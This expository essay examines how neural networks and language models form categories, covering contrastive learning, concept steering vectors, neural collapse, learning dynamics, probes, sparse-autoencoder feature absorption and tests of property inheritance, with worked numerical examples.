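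The rest may come from how the training alters each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The training signal teaches the network to ignore these alterations as well as spreading the embeddings evenly, according to *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019). A network that has to match a photograph of a dog to a shifted and discoloured copy can't rely on exact positions or colours. Other dogs share most of the features it can still use, such as the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur.

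The groups that emerge contain things that look alike, and they only partly coincide with kinds. Wu, Xiong and colleagues showed some of their worst failures, in which the ten nearest photographs all belonged to the wrong category but still resembled the one they were supposed to match.

The benefit seems to come from having to tell the pictures apart, whether or not the network compares their embeddings directly. Wu, Xiong and colleagues thought direct comparison was important, and on a smaller collection of pictures it scored 81%, against 63% for an ordinary classifier with a separate set of weights for each photograph. But Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*, later got such a classifier to work as well as SimCLR and MoCo v2, two of the leading contrastive methods at the time.

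### Subtracting averages in a language model

Researchers use the subtraction from the dog and cat example to look for concepts in language models. A language model computes an embedding at each layer for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Researchers collect passages that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others that don't. They average the embeddings in each group and subtract:

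*w* = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

This difference-of-means direction *w* plays the same role as (0, 4), although it has thousands of entries. To detect the concept, they multiply each entry of a new embedding *h* by the matching entry of *w* and add the products. A higher total means more of the concept. To steer the model towards the concept, they replace *h* with *h* + α*w* while the model generates text, where α sets the strength of the steering.

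*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested difference of means and other methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, both small by current standards. Each concept came with 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. A method's detection score was the probability that it would rank a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Difference of means had the highest average score, 0.942, though its lead over two other methods was not statistically significant.

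Another method in the same comparison used only passages that expressed the concept. It subtracted their average and found the direction in which the residuals varied most. It scored 0.652. Members usually differ from one another in different directions than they differ from non-members, although in the dogs and cats example both differences are in the second number.

A direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for steering a model to produce it. When another language model graded the steered text from 0 to 2, difference of means averaged 0.239, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. A linear probe, a classifier trained to find the direction that best separates the two sets of passages, scored 0.940 for detection but 0.098 for steering.

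Difference of means also beat sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful directions without labelled examples and scored 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its tests use the larger Gemma model and labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. So it isn't settled which of these methods steers better.

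### When comparison teaches a shortcut

A comparison picks out whatever separates the two groups, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. In AxBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that expressed each concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote the passages that didn't. The difference between the averages may therefore partly reflect differences in how the two models write. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and Wu, Arora and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models.

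Wu, Arora and colleagues also included harder negatives in the test, similar to near misses. For a concept about lending money, such a passage might use "bank" to mean the side of a river. GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages too, so recognising its style wouldn't help a method reject them. But they left these passages out of the training data, where the passages might have stopped a method from learning the shortcut.

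This can go wrong. Suppose the dog and cat embeddings have a third number for the background, and all the dogs were photographed on grass (5) and all the cats on sofas (−5). The difference between the averages is now (0, 4, 10), and most of it comes from the background. The first dog, moved to a sofa, has the embedding (10, 3, −5) and scores 12 − 50 = −38, so it is misclassified as a cat. More photographs of the same sort wouldn't help. But if half of the animals of each kind were on grass and half on sofas, the third number would average zero for both, and the difference would be (0, 4, 0).

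Contrast can also fail when the set of non-members is too narrow. With the original two-number embeddings, a car at (−10, 2) scores 8 on the dog and cat direction, the same as the average dog. Comparing dogs with cats shows only how those two categories differ. Separating dogs from cars requires a different direction, because their averages differ by (20, 0). And if two categories have the same average, as the matching and odd pairs of shoes did, subtracting one average from the other gives zero.

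People seem to do better than this, at least with paintings. In another of Kornell and Bjork's experiments, 80 students had to say whether new paintings were by any of the artists they had studied. Half were by other artists with similar styles. Students recognised 77% of the new paintings by interleaved artists and 67% of those by blocked artists, and they wrongly accepted the other artists' paintings about equally often in both cases. So interleaving taught them more than how to tell the twelve studied artists from one another.

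Instance discrimination can also be solved by a shortcut. Two crops from the same photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, so a network can often match them by colour without recognising anything in the picture. Ting Chen and colleagues, who developed SimCLR, suggested in 2020 that networks do this, and found that changing the colours as well as cropping made the embeddings much more useful. But changing the colours also trains the network to ignore colour, so it might be very good at recognising tomatoes and still be poor at telling ripe ones from green ones.

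## How categories form and tighten while a network trains

A network learns some distinctions early in training and others late, and late training can shrink distinctions it has already learned. So whether a category is vague or general may depend on when we look, as well as on which layer.

### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order of learning exactly for a very simple network. The network receives a code for an item and has to predict the item's properties. One example has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The canary can fly, for example, and the salmon can swim.

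This network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. Its knowledge breaks down into modes, each linking a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties. The first mode covers what all four items have in common, the second separates animals from plants, the third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose. A mode's strength *s* reflects how much of the table of items and properties it accounts for. The four strengths are √7, √3, 1 and 1, in that order.

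Let *a* be how much of a mode the network has learned by time *t*. If the weights start out small and random, then

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the tiny amount that the network happens to start with, and τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. The amount learned rises along an S-shaped curve from *a*₀ to *s*. Its rate of growth at any moment is 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ, so a mode grows slowly while *a* is small, faster in the middle, and slowly again as it approaches *s*. The slow start comes from having two layers, because the weights in each layer grow in proportion to those in the other, and at first both are close to zero.

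With τ = 1 and *a*₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Time | Common to all (*s* = 2.65) | Animal or plant (*s* = 1.73) | Canary or salmon (*s* = 1) | Prediction that salmon fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 16% | 7% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 99% | 86% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0.02 |

At time 2 the network has nearly finished learning to separate animals from plants, but it has learned barely a third of the difference between a canary and a salmon. It therefore predicts, to some degree, that the salmon can fly. When fully learned, the three modes contribute 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5 to that prediction, which add up to zero, but the network learns the negative contribution last. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with that of children who believe worms have bones, though nobody has told them so.

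A network with a single layer of weights could represent the same facts, but it would learn all the modes at nearly the same time and would never go through a stage of predicting that salmon can fly. The order therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on what it can represent. In earlier simulations, a more realistic, nonlinear network learned in a similar order, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual items.

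The network also generalizes more broadly early in training. If we teach it that the canary has a new property, changing only the weights from its hidden layer to that property, it extends the property to other items according to how similar their embeddings in that layer are to the canary's. At time 1, it predicts the property with a strength of 0.82 for the salmon and 0.56 for the oak. By the end of training, these strengths fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Young children will also extend a new fact such as "warm-blooded" to distantly related things, and they become more selective as they get older.

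Each mode also contains a kind of prototype. For the animal and plant mode, it is a weighted average of all four items' properties, with negative weights for the plants. In this example it is proportional to the average animal minus the average plant, so the prototype includes the contrast between the two categories from the beginning.

Some categories never form. Saxe and colleagues calculated when a network can find a group of items that tend to share certain features in a table full of irrelevant ones. Below a threshold, the network doesn't learn the category. But the threshold is fairly low. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a network can find a category of 40 items and 40 features even when those features stand out only moderately from the noise.

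### Does the vague come first?

Ribot claimed that a confused generic image comes before both the particular and the general. The network seems to fit this description at time 1, when the canary and the salmon have similar embeddings and a fact about one spreads easily to the other. It represents little that is specific to the canary, and it has hardly separated animals from plants.

But the network learns distinctions in order of strength, not breadth. In the example, broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties. Suppose that canaries and salmon also had opposite values, +1 and −1, on two further properties that don't apply to plants. The strength of the canary-salmon distinction would rise from 1 to about 2.24, while the animal-plant distinction would stay at 1.73, so the network would learn the finer distinction first. Saxe and colleagues describe similar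 cases, in which sharply opposed categories lower in a hierarchy gain an advantage over the broader ones above them.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found something like this reversal in an experiment with photographs. They took a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of thing and merged the labels in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten groups that matched the original kinds, although the network had received only five labels. The groups drew together into five only after the network had labelled every training picture correctly. Airplanes and dogs have little in common apart from the label, so it isn't surprising that the broad category formed last.

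Even when the broad distinction comes first, the network differs from Russell's toddler, who can't tell one dog from another. Saxe and colleagues' network receives a separate code for every item from the start, so only its hidden layer is vague. Its finest distinctions are also between kinds rather than individuals, since "canary" covers many birds. By the end of training it has learned what animals share and how a canary differs from a salmon, but it has no step that compares the two. In Russell's terms, it has moved from the jelly to the heap of shot but has not yet formed a general idea from the heap.

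### Collapse onto the average

The merging of the ten groups into five is part of a wider pattern. A classifier that labels every training picture correctly can still lower its loss with more training. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Further training keeps raising these probabilities, and the loss does not reward preserving differences between two dogs with the same label.

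Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late stage in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, using three network designs and seven image datasets. They measured the last layer's embeddings, from which the network computes its answer. The embeddings of the training images in each class moved closer to their class average. The class averages became about equally far from the overall average, with nearly the same angle between every pair. The weights that score each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average, and the network increasingly assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call these changes neural collapse.

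Snell and colleagues designed their network to classify by the nearest average, but here ordinary training leads to the same rule. Complete collapse would also remove the difference between prototype and exemplar models. If every stored dog has the average dog's embedding, comparing a new picture with all the dogs gives the same answer as comparing it with the average, as long as the classes are the same size.

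To measure how tightly the classes have drawn in, Papyan and colleagues compare the variation within classes with the variation between them:

(1/*C*) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here *C* is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how the embeddings vary around their class averages, and Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. The formula divides the variance within classes by the variance between them along each direction in which the class averages differ, then adds up these ratios and divides the sum by *C*. The dagger marks a form of division that skips directions in which the class averages don't differ.

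In the earlier example, the two dogs had embeddings of (10, 3) and (10, 1), and the two cats had embeddings of (10, −1) and (10, −3). Each animal is 1 away from its class average, so the variance within classes is 1. The class averages are each 2 away from the overall average, so the variance between classes is 4. The ratio is 1/4, and dividing by the number of classes, 2, gives 0.125. If training moved each animal to 0.1 away from its class average and the class averages stayed the same, the measure would fall to 0.00125.

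The measure is relative, since multiplying every embedding by ten would leave it unchanged. A low value means that dogs differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from cats, though the differences between dogs may still be there. The measure also excludes differences in any direction in which the class averages agree. Ten class averages can differ in at most nine directions, while an embedding may have hundreds, so dogs could still differ in the remaining directions without affecting the measure.

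In a fully collapsed network, the last layer would lose the resemblances between classes as well as the differences between individuals, because the angles between classes are all equal. With *C* classes, the cosine similarity between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is −1/(*C* − 1), or about −0.001 for a thousand classes. The average leopard would then be no more similar to the average jaguar than to the average bookcase.

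Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the network classifies every training picture correctly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls neural collapse "often beneficial" and distinguishes it from model collapse, which affects generative models trained repeatedly on their own output.

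The evidence for a benefit is mixed. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new pictures rose during the late stage in 18 of 21 combinations of network and image collection, but the median gain was only about a third of a percentage point. All three falls occurred on the two collections with the most classes. Collapse may not have caused the gains, because longer training changes other things too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which tighter collapse on the training pictures went with worse performance on new ones. According to Yang and colleagues, one study found that new pictures collapse in the way that training pictures do, and another found that they don't.

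### Is a collapsed class vague?

Suppose the collapse were complete, so that every training picture of a dog had the same embedding. That embedding would be vague in Russell's sense, because it would fit thousands of dogs and nothing that used only this layer could tell them apart. But it would still be precise about the difference between dogs and cats, so by Russell's measure of an instrument's accuracy, the layer would score zero for a pair of dogs and high for a dog and a cat.

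The fuzzy outline of Galton's composite gives some idea of how much the faces varied. A collapsed embedding has no such blur, so someone who had only that embedding couldn't tell whether the network had learned from a thousand breeds or from a thousand pictures of one poodle.

The network's vagueness also has a different origin from the toddler's. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the network first separated airplanes from dogs and later moved them closer together, much as Taine noticed the differences between his trees and then forgot them.

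Complete collapse would make Russell's contrast impossible in that layer, because every residual would be zero and each member would be identical to the average. Tightening a category removes the differences a system would need to recognise that the average isn't one of the instances, so it doesn't make the category general.

### What survives

Yang and colleagues checked whether the original ten kinds had disappeared from a network trained on their five merged labels. By the usual measures, the network's embeddings had collapsed. The researchers reduced each embedding to two numbers and, for each merged label, ran a standard program that splits points into groups by distance. They told the program to look for two groups under each label but did not give it the original labels.

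They then trained a simple classifier to sort the network's embeddings into the ten recovered groups, and matched the groups to the original kinds in whichever way gave the best score. The classifier sorted over 93% of new pictures into the right kind, about as many as an identical network trained with all ten labels. The airplanes and the dogs had moved much closer to each other than to other classes, but they still formed separate groups after the network had gone through the training pictures 1,000 times.

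Two of the network designs that Yang and colleagues tested kept the finer groups within a merged class, but a third, VGG, didn't. The training settings also affected how clear the groups were. Merged kinds that looked alike tended to mix. With natural categories from a larger collection, bicycles mixed with motorcycles within a class of vehicles, and crabs mixed with lobsters, although buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. Kinds merged at random stayed much more separate.

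The last layer of such a network may therefore distinguish an airplane from a dog even if both have the same label, but it may be nearly vague between a crab and a lobster. The experiment tested kinds within a class, not individuals, so a layer that separates dogs from airplanes might still fail to distinguish one dog from another.

### Tight classes and new tasks

The surviving differences are useful if a later task depends on them. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, using nine versions of the loss. They measured how tight the classes were with

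*R*² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where distance is one minus cosine similarity. *R*² is 0 when two members of a class are as far apart as any two pictures, and 1 when all the members of each class have embeddings that point in the same direction.

They then kept each network's last-layer embeddings fixed and trained a simple classifier on them for other tasks, such as recognising car models or kinds of food. The tighter the ImageNet classes, the worse the embeddings worked on average. The rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

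The losses differ in several ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature, within one of them. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased *R*² from 0.24 to 0.56. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it again to 0.08 increased *R*² to 0.77 and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, while accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%. The second increase is more informative because the extra tightness greatly reduced accuracy on cars without improving it on the original task.

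Tight classes did help when the new task used the old categories. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new classifier to recognise the ImageNet classes from a limited number of pictures, the networks with tighter classes did better. Slightly tighter classes also helped with a collection of 37 breeds of cat and dog, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues described the tighter networks as overfitted to the classes, not to the individual training pictures. Such networks may work well for the old categories but lack details that another task needs.

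These results also show that an ordinary classifier can be far from collapse. With the standard loss, which Papyan and colleagues also used, *R*² was only 0.35, and it peaked early in training and then fell. Papyan and colleagues deliberately kept training well after their networks classified almost every training picture correctly. Their networks show where training can lead, but a network in use may have stopped training much earlier.

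### Robins and penguins in language models

A language model's training differs from an image classifier's because slightly different words are likely to follow "robin" and "penguin". Training therefore favors keeping the two birds distinct, even if the model groups them together. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares the categories in such models with people's.

Shani and colleagues used three psychological studies from the 1970s in which people judged how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took embeddings of these words from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. All the models were open, because companies don't release the embeddings inside their closed models.

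Shani and colleagues grouped each model's embeddings by distance and compared the groups with the human categories, using a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at their best layer. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters, small by 2025 standards, reached 0.60.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of each item, such as "robin", and that of its category name, such as "bird". At the input layer, the rank correlation with people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that predict the next word.

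Shani and colleagues conclude that these models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure. The evidence for the claim about boundaries is stronger. The typicality test compares items with the category's name, but the embedding of "bird" may not lie near the average of the embeddings of birds. Robins could lie close to that average and penguins far from it even if the word "bird" lay somewhere else. The test therefore shows only that a model's category names are poor guides to typicality, which is a weaker finding than the conclusion about internal structure.

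Their comparison of efficiency has a more serious problem. They score any way of dividing items into groups by adding two quantities:

𝓛 = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. With *N* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂, …, it is log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ log₂ *n*ₖ. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to its group's average. The two are added, with their relative weight β set to 1. A lower total means a better balance between compressing the items and retaining their details.

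Grouping the two dogs and two cats from the earlier example by species has a complexity of 2 − 1 = 1 bit and a distortion of 1, for a total of 2. A vet deciding which animals to put on a diet might instead group the larger dog with the larger cat, and the smaller dog with the smaller cat. The complexity would still be 1 bit, but the distortion would be 4, for a total of 5. The vet's groups could still be more useful for that decision, despite their higher total.

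Shani and colleagues found that the groups formed from the models' embeddings always had lower totals than the human categories, and concluded that models compress more aggressively while people preserve richer meaning. But the lower totals are weak evidence that models and people represent concepts differently. Distortion is calculated from a model's embeddings even when the categories are human, and k-means, the algorithm that formed the models' groups, works by reducing this distortion. That gave it a large advantage over categories that people had drawn up for other purposes. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's total and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

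### One layer at a time

Shani and colleagues' results for separate layers are less open to this objection. Across families of models, the layers whose groups best matched human categories tracked typicality less well than the input layer did. The layer that best separates birds from furniture is therefore not the best one for distinguishing a typical bird, such as a robin, from an atypical one, such as a penguin. This doesn't show that these layers collapsed, though, because a layer can contain plenty of detail about individual birds that is unrelated to how typical they are.

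The layer that best matches human categories can also change during training. Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved copies of OLMo-7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. It then improved only gradually, but the best-matching layer shifted from the 29th to the 23rd. Someone who examined only the 29th layer could have mistaken this shift for a change in what the whole model had learned.

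In image classifiers, the loss of detail seems to happen mainly near the output. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had very similar embeddings until roughly the last third of their layers. The choice of loss also made little difference when they trained the whole network further on each new task instead of keeping its last layer fixed. Average accuracy on the new tasks was 86.2% with the standard loss and 85.6% with squared error, even though squared error had produced by far the tightest classes and the worst fixed embeddings. Either the earlier layers had kept the necessary detail or the network could quickly relearn it. Neither result directly measures how well each layer distinguishes one dog from another.

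The same photograph of Rex can therefore have a distinctive embedding halfway through a network, an embedding close to the average dog's in the last layer, and the label "dog" at the output. The last layer may be vague between Rex and other dogs even though an earlier layer isn't. For Russell's contrast, the last layer could supply the summary and the earlier layer the instance, but only if a later step used both. An ordinary classifier computes its label from the last layer alone.

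## Tests of whether a network's category can be used as general

A network may have an average of dogs in one layer and a distinctive embedding of Rex in another without ever using the average as a summary of dogs. The best evidence that a person has a general idea is what they do with it. Suppose Anna hears that yesterday's heron broke its wing, and then sees a heron fly past. Her response would show whether she has a general idea of herons. Researchers can similarly test a network's categories by checking what the network, or a program that reads its embeddings, can do with them.

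A usable abstraction is a category representation that carries over to new cases and supports inferences about the category's members without being confused with them. This definition suggests four tests. In the carry-over test, whatever separates dogs from cats in some circumstances must also separate them in others. In the members test, the system must still tell one dog from another. In the inference test, a fact about dogs must extend to a new dog but not to a cat. In the rule test, the system must base its answers on what makes an animal a dog, not on background such as grass.

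A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A layer that gave every dog the same embedding would do well on the carry-over test but fail the members test, and a list with a separate entry for each animal would do the reverse.

### Carrying over to new conditions

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers often train a linear probe, or readout, which scores the embedding by a weighted sum of its numbers. Normally they train it on some examples and test it on others from the same conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) used a harder test, cross-condition generalisation, in which the readout is tested on whole conditions that were left out of its training.

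Suppose a network sees dogs and cats, outdoors and indoors, and gives each combination an embedding of three numbers:

| | Animal | Setting | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 1 | 1 | *h* |
| Cat outdoors | −1 | 1 | −*h* |
| Dog indoors | 1 | −1 | −*h* |
| Cat indoors | −1 | −1 | *h* |

The third number is *h* times the product of the other two. A readout trained on all four combinations can separate dogs from cats perfectly for any value of *h*, using only the first number.

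A readout trained only on the outdoor animals has less information. The outdoor dog and cat differ by (2, 0, 2*h*), so the natural weights are (1, 0, *h*), with a threshold of zero. The outdoor dog scores 1 + *h*², but the indoor dog scores 1 − *h*² and the indoor cat scores *h*² − 1.

| *h* | Indoor dog's score | Outdoor readout used indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always right |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Always right |
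| 1 | 0 | Can only guess |
| 2 | −3 | Always wrong |

When *h* is 1, all four embeddings are equally far apart, so the two dogs are no more alike than a dog and a cat. The network has in effect stored four separate facts. An ordinary test would still separate dogs from cats perfectly.

When *h* is 2, the readout does worse than guessing, which means the embeddings contain the distinction with its sign reversed. Something similar seems to happen in people's brains. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a readout to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When they applied it to the prey's position, it was right 73% of the time for the prey the person had chosen to chase, but only 32% of the time for the prey they hadn't chosen. The researchers took the 32% as a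 sign of an inverted code, since a brain area with no relevant information would give about 50%.

A category can carry over without the network losing other detail. When *h* is 0, the four embeddings form a square, and a readout can pick out the animal or the setting but not the grouping of outdoor dogs with indoor cats. When *h* is 0.5, it can pick out that grouping too, and dogs and cats still carry over. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of distortions of the square allows both. If the network instead put all dogs at one point and all cats at another, as in complete neural collapse, the category would carry over perfectly, but a readout could recover nothing else.

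Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Every so often, the responses and rewards for all four pictures changed at once, without any signal. After experiencing the change with one picture, the monkeys did better than chance on pictures they hadn't yet seen since the change, so they seem to have learned that there were two contexts.

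Bernardi and colleagues used four pictures in two contexts, which made eight conditions that can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary readouts could recover nearly all 35 groupings from each of the three brain areas studied, but only a few groupings carried over to conditions left out of training. Just after a picture appeared, for example, an ordinary readout could identify the context from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but it did no better than chance when tested on left-out conditions.

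Just before a picture appeared, the context carried over in all three areas, but less well on trials where the monkeys then made a mistake. The accuracy of ordinary readouts didn't differ significantly between correct and mistaken trials. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that behaviour depends on how the embeddings are arranged as well as on the information in them.

Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. A readout of the trained network could almost perfectly recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, including splits the network hadn't been taught. But when a readout was trained on some digits and tested on the others, only odd/even and large/small carried over better than they would if the digits' representations were arranged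 at random.

However, the network had already been trained on all eight digits, and only the readout was tested on digits it had not been trained on. The test therefore shows that the network had put the odd digits into a common format, but it does not show that the network would have grouped a 9 with them.

### Carrying over to new words

A stricter test requires the network itself to transfer what it has learned to new words. An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, taught language models to translate sentences from one artificial language into another. The models first practised with one vocabulary. They then trained on simple sentences with the same grammar but a second vocabulary, which shared only punctuation with the first. Finally, they had to translate more complicated sentences in the second vocabulary.

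Practice might help a model for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as getting used to the format. An and colleagues therefore gave other copies of the models a contrast task that used the same vocabulary as the practice task but reversed the word order of the translations.

| Practice before the second vocabulary | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Same grammar, different words | 71.9% | 47.9% |
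| Reversed grammar, different words | 16.0% | 8.1% |

The figures are the share of sentences that each model translated exactly. Practice helped only when the grammar was the same, so the models must have learned something about the grammar that didn't depend on particular words. Both models had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which An and colleagues found to be critical. They also describe the models as learning in two stages, first memorising and later abstracting.

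This is strong evidence of carry-over, though the models needed some training on the new words. The experiment is less informative about the members test, because a model that can handle any noun in a certain position might not keep track of which noun it was.

### From one version of an object to another

*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) studies categories whose members vary. Ferry and colleagues trained a network to fill in hidden tiles on boards of numbered tiles. Each object was a fixed arrangement of nine tiles on a plain background, and the network was trained without labels for which object was on the board.

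In one experiment, Ferry and colleagues trained the network on boards containing ten "fuzzy" objects, in which some positions could hold different tiles, just as a face's eyes can be open or closed. Each object had two versions. They then trained a probe to name the object from the embeddings of tiles in one version and tested it on the other. The probe was right every time at two of the network's three attention steps, in which each tile's embedding takes in information from the other tiles.

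As with the digits, the network had already seen both versions, while the probe had been trained on only one. The test was also fairly easy because each object had only two versions. Still, the result shows that the network represented the two versions in a shared way that a simple readout could use.

A readout can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Ferry and colleagues used a version of the task without fuzzy objects. They took a hidden tile from object A and replaced the part of its embedding that indicated the object with the same part of an embedding averaged over many tiles of object B. The network then tended to fill in the tile that B would have had at that position. The effect was only slightly weaker than when they copied that part from the matching tile of B.

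The average contained no information about which tile was missing, but the network could combine it with the tile's position to work out the answer. This is close to using a composite as a summary, because the network went from the average to a particular tile without treating the average itself as a tile. However, the average was taken over the parts of one object, not the members of a kind, so it stood for B as a friend's average face stands for the friend.

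Ferry and colleagues don't report a probe for which version of a fuzzy object was on the board, so their experiment doesn't settle the members test. The network's final output embeddings grouped by tile, so a probe could probably identify the version from a tile that differed between the two versions. The embeddings of tiles that both versions shared might not contain that information.

There is better evidence about positions within an object. Probes for the object worked perfectly at positions left out of training, and probes for the position were over 80% accurate on objects left out of training. But in the update from the last attention step, where tiles from the same object grouped together, a probe couldn't recover a hidden tile's position. The position was readable again once the network had added that update to the tile's existing embedding. Testing only the update would have suggested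 that the network no longer represented the parts of an object differently.

### When a narrower feature takes over

A category can also fail because one of its members is represented too separately. This happens with sparse autoencoders, one of the tools for finding concepts in language models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each embedding *h* by adding up a few directions from a long list. If *d*ᵢ is a direction of length 1 and *a*ᵢ is the amount of it used, which can't be negative, a common version of its training minimises

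‖*h* − Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or using them strongly. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

David Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether features that seem to stand for a category respond to all of its members. They used the first letters of words as categories because membership is easy to check. They found features that generally responded to words beginning with S but not to some of them, such as "short". A feature specific to that word was active instead and carried the information about its first letter. They called this effect "feature absorption".

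This happens because of the penalty on the amounts. Suppose that the embeddings of most S words contain a direction *u*, and that the embedding of "short" is *u* + *v*, where *v* is specific to the word. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with one feature for *u* and one for *v* would rebuild "short" with an amount of 1 of each, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature points along *u* + *v* instead, it can rebuild "short" by itself with an amount of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, in which the S feature is inactive.

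A child might similarly call every other dog in the neighbourhood "dog" but exclude the family's own from the category because it has a name, "Rex".

In these cases the tool seems to be mainly at fault. Chanin and colleagues trained an ordinary linear readout that found the first letter from the model's embeddings, even for words that did not activate the S feature. In the example, multiplying an embedding by *u* gives 1 for "short", as it does for other S words. If a readout trained on other S words had also missed "short", that would have been a reason to suspect the model.

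Changing the size of the autoencoder or the strength of the penalty didn't solve the problem. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder as a remedy. Its features come in nested groups, and the smallest group is trained to rebuild every embedding without the others. If that group contains *u* but nothing specific to "short", the squared error for "short" is 2 without *u* and 1 with it. The general feature therefore has to respond to "short" as well.

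This reduces absorption but can cause another fault. With only one feature to cover all the S words, the autoencoder can lower its error a little by tilting that feature from *u* towards *v*, especially if "short" is common. The general feature then contains a trace of one member. Chanin and other colleagues called this "hedging" in 2025 and found that it affects the inner groups of Matryoshka autoencoders.

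### Passing a property to a new member

If you learn that a wug is a robin, you can infer that a wug can fly. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether language models make such inferences. They began with pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model got a pair right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin", so guessing would be right half the time.

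They then introduced a made-up word. A model had to give "can fly" a higher probability after reading that a wug is a robin than after reading that a wug is a penguin. In the hardest version, the model read both that a wug is a robin and that a dax is a penguin, and had to give "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax. The distractor sentence about the penguin came either before or after the one about the robin.

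| Test with animals | Average accuracy of 22 models |
|---|---|
| Known animals | 67.1% |
| New member, no distractor | 68.9% |
| New member, distractor first | 59.2% |
| New member, distractor in between | 47.2% |

The models seemed to pass properties on to new animals quite well until they had to keep two of them apart. Even the 68.9% is partly misleading, because on pairs where a model wrongly preferred "A penguin can fly", it still got the matching question about wugs right 41% of the time. Some of its correct answers therefore can't have come from knowing about robins and penguins.

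GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, tended to assign the property to whichever animal the text had mentioned last. With the distractor in between, it scored 26 points below chance, even counting only pairs for which it got the basic fact right. A model that chose between the animals at random would score about 50%. A model that always chose the last-mentioned animal would score 0% with the distractor in between and 100% with the distractor first, so a good score in one order means little without a good score in the other.

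The model has the right fact but applies it to the wrong individual, like a shopkeeper who asks the next Smith who comes in to pay another Smith's debt.

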